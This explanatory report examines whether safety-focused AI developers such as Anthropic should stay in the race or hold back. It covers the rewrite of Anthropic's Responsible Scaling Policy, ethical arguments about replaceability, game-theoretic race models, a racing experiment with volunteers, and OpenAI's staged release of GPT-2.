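# If safety-focused AI groups hold back, do rivals take over the technology and the public story?

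## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Some leading AI companies say they exist partly to reduce the dangers of the technology they build. OpenAI's founders gave such a reason in 2015, and so did the former OpenAI employees who started Anthropic in 2021. This report calls such companies safety-focused developers, a term that describes their stated aim, not their conduct. The usual argument for building a technology one fears is that less careful rivals would otherwise set the pace and tell the public what AI safety means.

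The clearest written version of that answer is in the introduction to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others kept training and releasing AI systems without strong ones, the world could end up less safe. In that case, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would no longer be able to study how to make AI safe. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen", though it looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument is therefore a forecast, and Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy because of it. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps both the warning and the caveat almost unchanged.

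### What Anthropic promised, dropped and put in its place

Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. It contained "if-then" commitments, under which Anthropic would need stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to give real help in making a biological weapon. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, which Anthropic began applying to some models in May 2025, includes filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and protection against theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters). The higher levels remained largely undefined. When announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped to define them once it knew more about what the models could do.

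The threat of stopping gave the scheme its force. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still publicly pledged "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy let the company loosen its restrictions in some circumstances, and later versions broadened them. Williams and Freund trace this change in a footnote to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research centre GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US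 government to regulate. Williams and Freund read this as making every commitment in the old policy conditional in principle.

Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause, though it did not loosen any safeguard already in force. Anthropic now keeps one list of what it plans to do whatever others do, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, and another of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. It does not promise to do the things on the industry list alone. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights moved to that list. As Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and would lower it if competitors fell short; now it starts lower and will go higher if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

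In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties to publish. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and the company grades its own progress on them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, gives the company's view of the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. According to the policy's version log (Anthropic, 2026), the company added a clarification in April, after readers asked about pausing, that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which does not commit it to pausing.

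### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it since February 2025. Before joining Anthropic, he had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, develop the idea of such policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post in his own name, he took much of the responsibility for the change. His reasons overlap with the official ones but don't quite match them, and he wrote that his account of what changed and the leadership's were both honest.

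He also argued that the old rules put pressure on the people who assess risk. If they had declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, Anthropic would have had to stop, which would have greatly harmed the company and, in his view, done little good for anyone else. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt drawn towards convenient ones. The safeguards tied to those thresholds also seemed unachievable to him. He saw no plausible way to protect model weights from state-backed thieves in time without a pause that might last years.

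Karnofsky also described a grey zone, in which a company cannot convincingly show that the risk is low or that it is high. Anthropic switched on ASL-3 because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. Nine months later, after much work, including a randomised trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. A company that stopped in the grey zone would have little evidence to show a government, and Karnofsky expected most people to think it was crying wolf.

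Karnofsky argued that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that it would probably help them raise money and hire. This is displacement, in which a rival gains the technical lead, customers or public influence that someone else gave up by holding back. He also rejected the common comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual betrayal, because he doubted that every AI company has that preference. He named no companies and cited no episodes, so this part of the defence rests on his judgement of them. He objected to promising a lone pause in advance, but did not rule out that one might someday be right.

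Many readers thought Anthropic had promised exactly that. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to the mast. When he asked them about an older, vaguer assurance that Anthropic would not advance AI capabilities, they had pointed him to the RSP as the explicit commitment to hold the company to.

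As evidence, Habryka cited a public exchange that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A critic had complained that the RSP left it unclear when Anthropic would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted a bolded passage that committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. He called the criticism lazy. Habryka granted that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, but complained that its staff had brushed aside anyone who predicted that it would use that right. He compared this to a website that tells users its privacy policy forbids sharing their messages, then amends the policy a week later and shares them.

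Hubinger answered that he had described what the text said at the time and had not predicted that it would stay the same. Commenters had also quoted Karnofsky's earlier writing on if-then commitments back at him. He replied that he had always expected such policies to work by shaping regulation, and that the same report had proposed an escape clause for the case where someone outside the commitments was close to building more capable models. Habryka largely accepted this. He had found Karnofsky consistent over the years, but other employees had told Habryka something different. Karnofsky said there was probably some truth in the charge that people had chosen careers because of the promise, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

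The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Anthropic stayed within the letter of its policy, which it could always amend. Hardly anyone disputes that it gave the impression of having bound itself, since Karnofsky himself wrote that Anthropic was responsible for people believing this. The rewrite also went further than the old exception, which applied only when another developer reached a threshold first. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic is now willing to get there first itself (unless it has a clear lead, when separate commitments apply). It seems fair to say that Anthropic broke a promise in the everyday sense, and did so openly and ahead of time.

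Several critics supported Anthropic's decision to drop the promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wanted people to hold the company to account for having made the promise. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to prefer candour to a commitment that Anthropic would not have honoured. They still worried that companies that had modelled their policies on the RSP would copy the looser commitments but not the new reporting.

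### Ways of holding back, and what each can cost

Anthropic wrote about a developer that pauses, but people apply the same reasoning to quite different acts. Holding back can mean choosing not to build, train, release, sell or speak, and the losses depend on the choice.

A group that never builds frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) gives up the most. It loses the revenue, the staff who want to work on such models, and the chance to study them from the inside. A developer that delays training loses time. It might, for example, put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Rivals gain from this only if they use the delay well and the developer cannot make up the lost time.

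A developer that builds a model but withholds its release, as more than one did in 2026, can still use the model for its own research, so it may lose customers while keeping its technical position. It can also reverse that decision later, which is not possible after publishing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

A group that refuses one customer can still sell its model to everyone else, so the question is whether that customer can find a substitute. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War is the best-known case. A group that stays silent loses no computing power and perhaps no sales, but it gives up its part in the public argument.

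A second distinction is between two things a group can lose, its technical position and the public story. Its technical position is the quality of its models, along with the money and people needed to keep improving them. The public story is the account that the press, voters and officials come to use of what AI's dangers are, who is to blame and what should be done. Much of the contest over that story is framing, or presenting an issue so that some aspects seem more important than others. Test scores and sales figures can show who leads in technology, but they are poor evidence about the public story. That evidence has to come from surveys, news coverage and the wording of laws.

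A group that holds back could fall behind in the technology but gain influence over the public story. Williams and Freund thought that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved others to act. Karnofsky expected a company that stopped alone to lose on both counts, because it would fall behind and, in the political climate of early 2026, look deluded. No leading developer had tried a pause, so neither view had been tested.

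### Five claims inside the argument

The case for staying in the race is really several claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject others:

1. Others would do it anyway.
2. The one who holds back loses ground.
3. Those who gain are less careful.
4. A place at the front brings influence over others.
5. Silence lets others define the issue.

The claim that others would do it anyway is about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if you did not. Anthropic's RSP formally includes this argument as marginal risk analysis, in which the company argues that its systems add relatively little danger, given the danger that other companies' systems pose regardless. If such an analysis plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. A rival might do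 the same thing eight months later, or do it less well. Holding back would then have some effect, either an eight-month delay or a weaker model, which may or may not justify what the company gives up.

A developer that holds back loses ground only if rivals do the work it gives up and the resulting gap lasts. Anthropic's experience is slight evidence against this happening. The company reported that it had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place unilaterally and that the burden on its operations was reasonable. But adding safeguards to a product is much less of a burden than stopping work on the next one, so this is little evidence about the effects of a long pause.

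The claim that those who gain are less careful is a comparison of how developers behave, which can change. If a careful developer keeps up with its rivals by gradually giving up the precautions that set it apart, the difference between them shrinks, and the public has less reason to care which of them leads. This makes Version 3.0 awkward for Anthropic, which cited the carelessness of others as a reason for dropping one of the commitments that had distinguished it. The company's defenders can fairly answer that it kept every working safeguard and now publishes more than before.

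Influence over others could come through what Anthropic calls a race to the top, in which competitors match one another's safety practices to win staff, customers and approval. The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which competitors cut safety work because each fears falling behind. Anthropic credits the first RSP with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar policies within months. This claim is in tension with the one about replaceability, because a company that changes what its rivals do is hard to replace and may also make them go faster. The two claims are compatible only if the company mostly affects how carefully its rivals work and hardly affects how fast, which its defenders have to show.

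A looser form of the argument, which does not appear in Anthropic's passage on pausing, is about who gets to explain AI's dangers if safety-focused groups stay silent. This concern cannot by itself justify building AI, because professors and campaigners speak about AI without owning a frontier model. The argument also needs the premise that people listen more to those who build it. Karnofsky gave a version of this premise when he wrote that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw.

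The case for building depends on two claims being at least partly true: that others would build the technology anyway, and that the rivals who gain would be less careful. If nobody else would build it, holding back removes the danger. If the rivals are just as careful, the public loses little when they pull ahead. Influence is an additional benefit, and someone could doubt that claim entirely while still preferring that the most careful company leads. Whether the claims hold can also depend on the act. A refused contract may go to a competitor within weeks, while postponing a training run may sacrifice very little.

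### Where people stand

Anthropic's leaders accept the argument about pausing alone, so in the RSP they favour outside bodies with authority over every frontier developer as the best way to put their industry-wide recommendations into force. In the meantime, they say, they cannot follow those recommendations by themselves. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, said after the rewrite that Anthropic had misjudged how favourable the climate for policy and coordination would be by 2026. Some outsiders go further. In a comment Mowshowitz reproduced, the researcher known as davidad said he thought voluntary slowdowns had been reasonable in 2024, as small steps towards an agreement among many parties. He no longer thought such an agreement plausible, and concluded that "racing is the right move" for most people now alive as well as for profit.

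People who want a halt often agree that one company's pause would achieve little by itself, and conclude that the company should use its influence to demand that everyone stop. Habryka would like Anthropic to stop scaling its models and campaign for a pause, though he thought it would look odd to do so merely because an old policy required it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of advanced AI, said that he had never trusted the RSP and asked only that others notice how such promises end. A halt is a stronger demand than pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

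People who think the dangers are overstated reject a premise that the other camps share. If advanced AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, a cautious company that falls behind has made a poor business decision and the public has lost very little. They fear instead that safety-focused developers will dominate the public story, and that governments will write rules that only large companies can afford to follow, to address harms that never arrive. US federal policy has lately suited them better than it has Anthropic, which complained in its announcement that officials had come to put competitiveness and growth first.

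A last group thinks the argument is self-serving. They say it lets a company do what would make it rich anyway, and that the company can cast almost any competitor as the less careful rival. Mowshowitz feared that pointing at competitors would become a universal excuse for going ahead, however risky the model. Habryka said that Anthropic's senior staff had gained social approval for their work from the old promises, and had since become very wealthy. Williams and Freund argued more mildly that a company that may proceed whenever its own contribution to the danger is small has a reason to find that it is small. The harshest critics call the whole enterprise safetywashing, which means presenting ordinary or token measures as serious safety work. Because Anthropic has a motive to believe the argument, its own forecast of what rivals would do is weak evidence until something outside the company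 supports it. Rivals may still be as careless as Anthropic fears.

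## When does theory say a cautious developer should stay in the race?

"If I don't do it, someone else will" is an old defence, familiar from arms dealing and weapons research. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover expected that most people would not take it very seriously when they looked at the cases in which it comes up. But he found it very hard to refute, especially for anyone who thinks we should choose between actions mainly by their consequences, which are the same if someone else would act anyway.

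Glover distinguished the defence that "someone else will do it" from similar ones, such as the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his best-known example against that claim, a hundred bandits raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. Troubled by conscience, they return a week later and each take a single bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet everyone goes as hungry as before. Glover's principle of divisibility holds that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm. This answers the claim that one's part is too small to matter, but not the claim that someone else will do it, because if one bandit stays at home and a substitute eats his share, the villagers are no better fed.

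Two years before Glover's paper, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case that fits AI closely. George is a chemist who needs work. An older colleague can get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research harder. Williams thought that a utilitarian would have to tell George to accept, and that this advice overlooked the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves.

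On this view, being replaceable does not excuse someone who takes part in a wrong. A getaway driver is guilty even if the gang had another driver waiting. Some critics of AI companies apply this reasoning to building a system that might kill everyone. They add that a firm rule makes sense even for people who care only about consequences, because nobody can foresee all the results of an action this large. Defenders reply that such rules have exceptions once others are already breaking them, and they note that few people blame Allied soldiers for killing in the Second World War. They can also deny that a careful company is doing wrong at all, in which case George's problem does not arise.

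Glover also discussed the difficulty that people would use the argument to rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour, according to the notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021). One way out is to keep the argument secret from most people, but a company that prints it in its safety policy can hardly do that. *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), an earlier version of the course, adds an objection from fairness. Glover assumed that only the difference an action makes to others counts, but someone who cares about fairness thinks it wrong to exempt oneself from a shared burden even when nobody suffers for it. This objection could be raised against a developer that wants the industry to slow down but keeps going until it does.

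Consequentialists accept the argument that someone else would do it, but insist on counting every consequence. If George's replacement would do more harm, George should take the job. But by taking part, a person may also speed up the work or make it respectable. Refusing may affect others too. Glover himself thought that acts of moral independence help to create a climate in which others feel less pressure to conform.

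### A break-even calculation

Suppose that some developer will eventually build a decisive AI system, one whose safety settles how things turn out. Let q be the chance that the cautious developer builds it if it takes part. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if the cautious developer builds it, and R the risk if a rival does. Finally, let a be the factor by which the cautious developer's presence multiplies everyone's risk, so that a value above 1 means it makes the whole race more dangerous. If it stays out, the risk is R. Taking part therefore helps only if

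a[qr + (1 − q)R] < R

Suppose r is 15%, R is 30% and q is one in four. The bracket then comes to 26.25%, which is better than 30%. The developer is half as dangerous as its rivals, but it has only one chance in four to use that advantage, so it lowers the overall risk by an eighth. That benefit disappears if the developer's presence raises everyone's risk by more than about 14% (a above 1.14). These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

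The table gives the break-even value of a for other assumptions, with R kept at 30%.

| Chance of building the decisive system (q) | Cautious developer's risk 0% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 1 in 4 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.04 |
| 1 in 2 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.09 |

The right-hand column covers a developer that has dropped precautions to keep up. Its 25% risk is still lower than its rivals', but even with a 50% chance of winning, staying in the race reduces overall risk only if doing so raises everyone's risk by less than 9%.

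A developer's influence on its rivals can reverse the result. If a is 0.9, because rivals copy some of the developer's precautions, the total risk in the original example falls to about 23.6%. Even a developer with no hope of winning, or one no safer than its rivals, would lower the total risk by staying in the race whenever a is below 1. If the developer's presence speeds up the race enough to raise the risk by 20%, but rivals' copying lowers it by 10%, a is 1.08 and the total is 28.4%, still slightly better than staying out. We can judge whether a real developer should stay in only with evidence about what rivals copy and how much safety-focused companies have sped up the race.

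The calculation favors staying in the race in two ways. First, it assumes that a developer that stays out does nothing, although its people and money could go to other work, such as safety research on other companies' models or a campaign for regulation. Second, it assumes that somebody will certainly build the system. If the developer's absence created even a 10% chance that nobody built it, the risk of staying out would be 27%, and the break-even value of *a* would drop from 1.14 to 1.03.

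### When safety depends on the competition

So far r has been a fixed trait of the cautious developer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) instead models teams that each choose how careful to be under pressure from the others. Researchers who study AI races still cite it.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A weak team can win by being reckless when μ is small, but teams gain little by skimping on safety when μ is large, because capability then mostly decides the race.

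Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who builds the AI as long as it works, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, where e is the enmity between teams. But lowering safety also adds danger in the races the team would have won anyway, which are 1/n of all races when there are n teams. The gain and the added danger balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. With two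 teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With a third such team, each chooses s = 1/3 and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster when the teams know more:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
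| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The danger falls when there is less enmity between teams and when ability matters more. More teams usually increase the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and ability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

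In this model, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak also knows that it needs to gamble. When all capabilities are known, the leader sets its safety level, s, equal to its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and causes a disaster four times out of five if it builds the AI, while a leader that is a full point ahead takes every precaution. This is one reason to care about the measured gaps between AI developers. It is also a serious theoretical point in favour of a careful leader with a long lead, though the model gives no reason to expect that the careful team will be the one in the lead.

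None of these teams is quite like a safety-focused developer, since all have the same level of enmity and none is more careful by temperament. Armstrong and colleagues mention different levels of enmity as a possible refinement but do not work it out. This is easy to do for the case without information. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. If a third team joins with e = 0, meaning it cares only that whoever wins avoids a disaster, it chooses a safety level of about 0.68 in the new equilibrium, while the hostile teams lower theirs from 0.50 to 0.43. The third team wins about 14% of the time, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 54%.

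So a team that is much safer than its rivals, and cares only about safety, makes matters slightly worse by joining. Its rivals cut their precautions in response, which outweighs the good it does in the few races it wins. It also gives up some of its own precautions to have a chance of winning. But if a third hostile team would otherwise have taken its place, the right comparison is with 67%, and the careful team does a lot of good. Whether it helps therefore depends on whether it replaces a careless team or adds to the number of teams.

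This result comes from a simplified model that leaves out ways a newcomer could make AI safer. In the model, a team without rivals always takes full precautions and always succeeds, so competition is the only source of danger. In reality, a lone developer might not know how to make powerful AI safe, however long it took, and a newcomer could help by finding out and telling the others. The model also gives teams no way to persuade each other to be careful.

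Enmity also needs care when applied to real companies. It measures how much a team would dislike a rival's success, so a developer has none if it worries only about its rivals' carelessness, but a good deal if it thinks they would misuse a perfectly safe AI. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Telling the public that competitors are unfit to win increases it.

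### Why companies skimp, and what would let them stop

Armstrong and colleagues assume that working more safely means working more slowly. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, examines why a company would give up speed for safety. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators give a company reasons to make its products safe. Askell and her co-authors thought these incentives were weaker in AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how dangerous a complex model is, so they cannot insist on paying less for a riskier one. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. A company that does not pay for such harm has too little reason to prevent it.

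Meanwhile the company bears the whole cost of its precautions. It has to pay for testing and research, and may have to abandon a profitable product or lose the advantage of being first. That advantage can be large, because the first company to market can lock in customers and secure scarce chips, data and talent before its rivals do.

Yet Askell and colleagues did not assume that being first is always an advantage. A company that comes later can learn from the leader's research without paying for it, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. They cite work arguing that latecomers often end up better off. They therefore described their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. If the advantage is small in AI, the case for staying at the front is weaker, because a developer that delays gives up less and its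 rivals have less reason to cut corners.

It also matters whether the race has a finish line, after which the winner cannot be caught. Much writing about AI assumes it does, but Askell and colleagues thought the case for this speculative and suggested that companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. In such a race, a company that falls six months behind can catch up, but the pressure to move quickly lasts as long as competitors are close together. Here too, a leader well ahead of the field has less reason to trade safety for speed.

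"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" argues that many AI companies would prefer to be more careful than competition allows. This is a collective action problem, because each company would do better if all showed restraint, but none wants to go first. Restraint is more likely to hold when companies trust one another, when all of them gain a lot if everyone is careful, when a company that is careful alone loses little, when one that cheats gains little, and when everyone suffers badly if all cut corners. Outside oversight can help with trust, for instance, and joint research can increase the shared gains.

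People who argue that a lone pause would be ruinous reject the condition that a company can be careful alone without losing too much. They may be right, but then the useful question is what would reduce that loss. Askell and colleagues assumed that companies care only about profit so that they could study a worst case. They did not believe the assumption, and they warned that treating companies that way can be self-fulfilling.

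### Is racing a prisoner's dilemma?

People who favour racing often think they should race whatever a rival does. If the rival races, they must race to avoid defeat, and if it doesn't, they can win by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this view as a payoff matrix in *Against racing to AGI*, then argue against it. They write mainly about states, above all the United States and China. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work, and racing as letting the aim of getting there first drive one's decisions. The prize is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.

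The table shows what one player gets from each outcome, first as supporters of racing see it and then after each of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's three revisions. The matrix is symmetrical, so the same numbers apply to the other player.

| Outcome | Supporters' view | Racing is more dangerous | The prize is smaller | Cooperation is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
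| Only this player races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs in the supporters' column form a prisoner's dilemma. A player does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0).

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first assign a lower value to a mutual race. They argue that faster progress leaves less time for safety research with each generation of systems, and that testing for dangerous abilities is of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a test goes badly. Some dangers, such as a preventive war over AGI, would remain even if researchers knew how to make AI do what its makers intended. They also assign a lower value to winning alone, because one generation's lead might not be enough for dominance, and a rival that fell behind could steal the leading model or sabotage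 the data centre. Finally, they assign a higher value to mutual restraint, because countries that cooperate could agree on safety rules and ways to check that others follow them.

With the final numbers, racing is the better choice only if the other player races. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and who hunt the stag only if each trusts the others to join in.

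Restraint becomes attractive only with the last revision, which accounts for the gains from cooperation. This is also the revision that depends most on diplomacy that has yet to succeed. Lowering the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 leaves racing the better choice in every case, since 1 is still more than 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being the dominant strategy once the prize is smaller. That is strictly true, but in that column a player who races never does worse than one who holds back and sometimes does better. The payoff for holding back alone stays at 0 throughout, so none of the revisions improves that outcome.

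Taken literally, the final numbers make restraint the better choice if the chance that the other player also holds back is above one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the figures, which mainly rank the outcomes. A two-player game also makes trust look easier than it is. If restraint is worthwhile only when everybody joins in, and each of four rivals independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all four will is only 41%.

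They do not say whether a player should race against an opponent who will race no matter what, because they think no such opponent exists. A country that races gives its rivals a reason to race too. If it holds back, it can use the time to negotiate with them or deter them. When they wrote, they did not think a race to AGI had begun. In a newer paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still say that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, though they describe how firmly the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States.

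The possibility of a determined opponent is harder to dismiss for a company than for a state. If Karnofsky is right to doubt that every AI company prefers mutual restraint, neither this matrix nor the stag hunt describes the situation. A company also lacks most of a state's means of changing a rival's mind, such as sanctions and treaties. Even so, the company should not necessarily race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the dangers of a race, including human extinction, may be substantially worse than a rival's victory. If so, two players racing could be worse for both than one racing alone, and the best reply to a reckless opponent would be to stay out. The break-even calculation represents this possibility as a high value of a.

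### Volunteers in a simulated race

Direct evidence of how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company in a technological race against one other company.

In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything.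 This risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These payoffs favored taking just enough risk to win narrowly. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chose Unsafe every time and won had one chance in ten of keeping the money. But against an opponent who always played Safe, a player could win with a single Unsafe move and only a 10% risk of losing the money.

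Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not behave more safely than those facing 60%, and a player's taste for gambling did not predict unsafe choices. From the second round on, both risk groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The researchers then added the group with a 10% maximum, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

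The results about competition come from analyses that the researchers devised after the experiment. The clearest result is that players tended to follow each other. In a simple statistical model, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it. In a fuller model, they were 1.9 times as high for a player whose own last move had been Safe. The type of analysis registered in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, gave a weaker effect of about 1.3 times, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

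The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind encourages risk-taking, is shakier. Fernández Domingos and Han show how often players who were behind chose Unsafe only in a chart, where the rate is higher than for players who were ahead. In the simple model, players who were ahead were slightly more inclined to choose Unsafe (a coefficient of +0.106, not significant at the usual level). In the fuller models, players who were behind were more inclined to choose Unsafe when both players had just chosen Safe. The coefficient is −0.238 in one version (p = 0.113) and −0.296 in another that also accounts for a player's first move (p = 0.048). The second figure means that being one more step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. For players whose own last move was Unsafe, the same model's coefficients add up to a positive number, which means that those who were ahead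 were more likely to choose Unsafe again. It would be safer to say that falling behind may have encouraged risk-taking in some situations.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. When the maximum risk was 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy. But the simulation matched the volunteers' behavior only when the researchers gave success very little influence on which strategies spread and added a good deal of random variation.

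We cannot infer how Anthropic or OpenAI would respond to a competitor from a twenty-minute game played for a few pounds. The setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas people worry about AI because the harm would fall on everyone else. No group played without a rival, so the experiment cannot measure how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge. They also caution that one move did not necessarily cause the next, since both depended on everything earlier in the game.

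The tendency to copy an opponent is easier to believe than the other findings, because researchers have found it many times in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It gives some support to both sides of the argument about cautious developers. A newcomer that rivals see as racing could provoke them to take more risks. But players in the experiment were more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent played Safe, which is the kind of response a developer hoping to lead by example needs from its competitors.

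## What did AI developers lose when they held models back?

What a developer loses by holding back depends partly on how long a lead lasts, and leads in AI are short. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The median time in first place on that index is about seven weeks. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months on average, according to an Epoch estimate cited in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the leading US companies are usually a few months apart at most and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, according to an Associated Press story that ran as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

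The best score on Epoch's index has been rising by about 15 points a year, which is about 1.7 points in six weeks (15 × 6/52) and 5 in four months. These are averages, and scores jump when companies release models, so a company that delays briefly could lose first place or nothing at all. Six weeks may also bring more progress at Anthropic than elsewhere, because METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

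When leads are short, a company that stops can lose first place within weeks, but it would probably have lost it soon anyway and can regain it with its next model. Losing six weeks matters most if the race ends when someone builds a decisive system and a rival could build it in that time. Otherwise the loss barely changes q, the cautious developer's chance of building that system.

### GPT-2, Google's chatbots and the first Claude

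In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs. It published a small version but kept back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It then released bigger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. Two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already trained a model of the same size and put it online in August.

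Others did quickly replicate GPT-2, but OpenAI suffered no lasting loss. It was not selling the model, the two graduates did not become serious competitors, and GPT-3 put OpenAI well ahead in language models the following year. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight, though he thinks the worry was reasonable when OpenAI did not yet know what the model could do.

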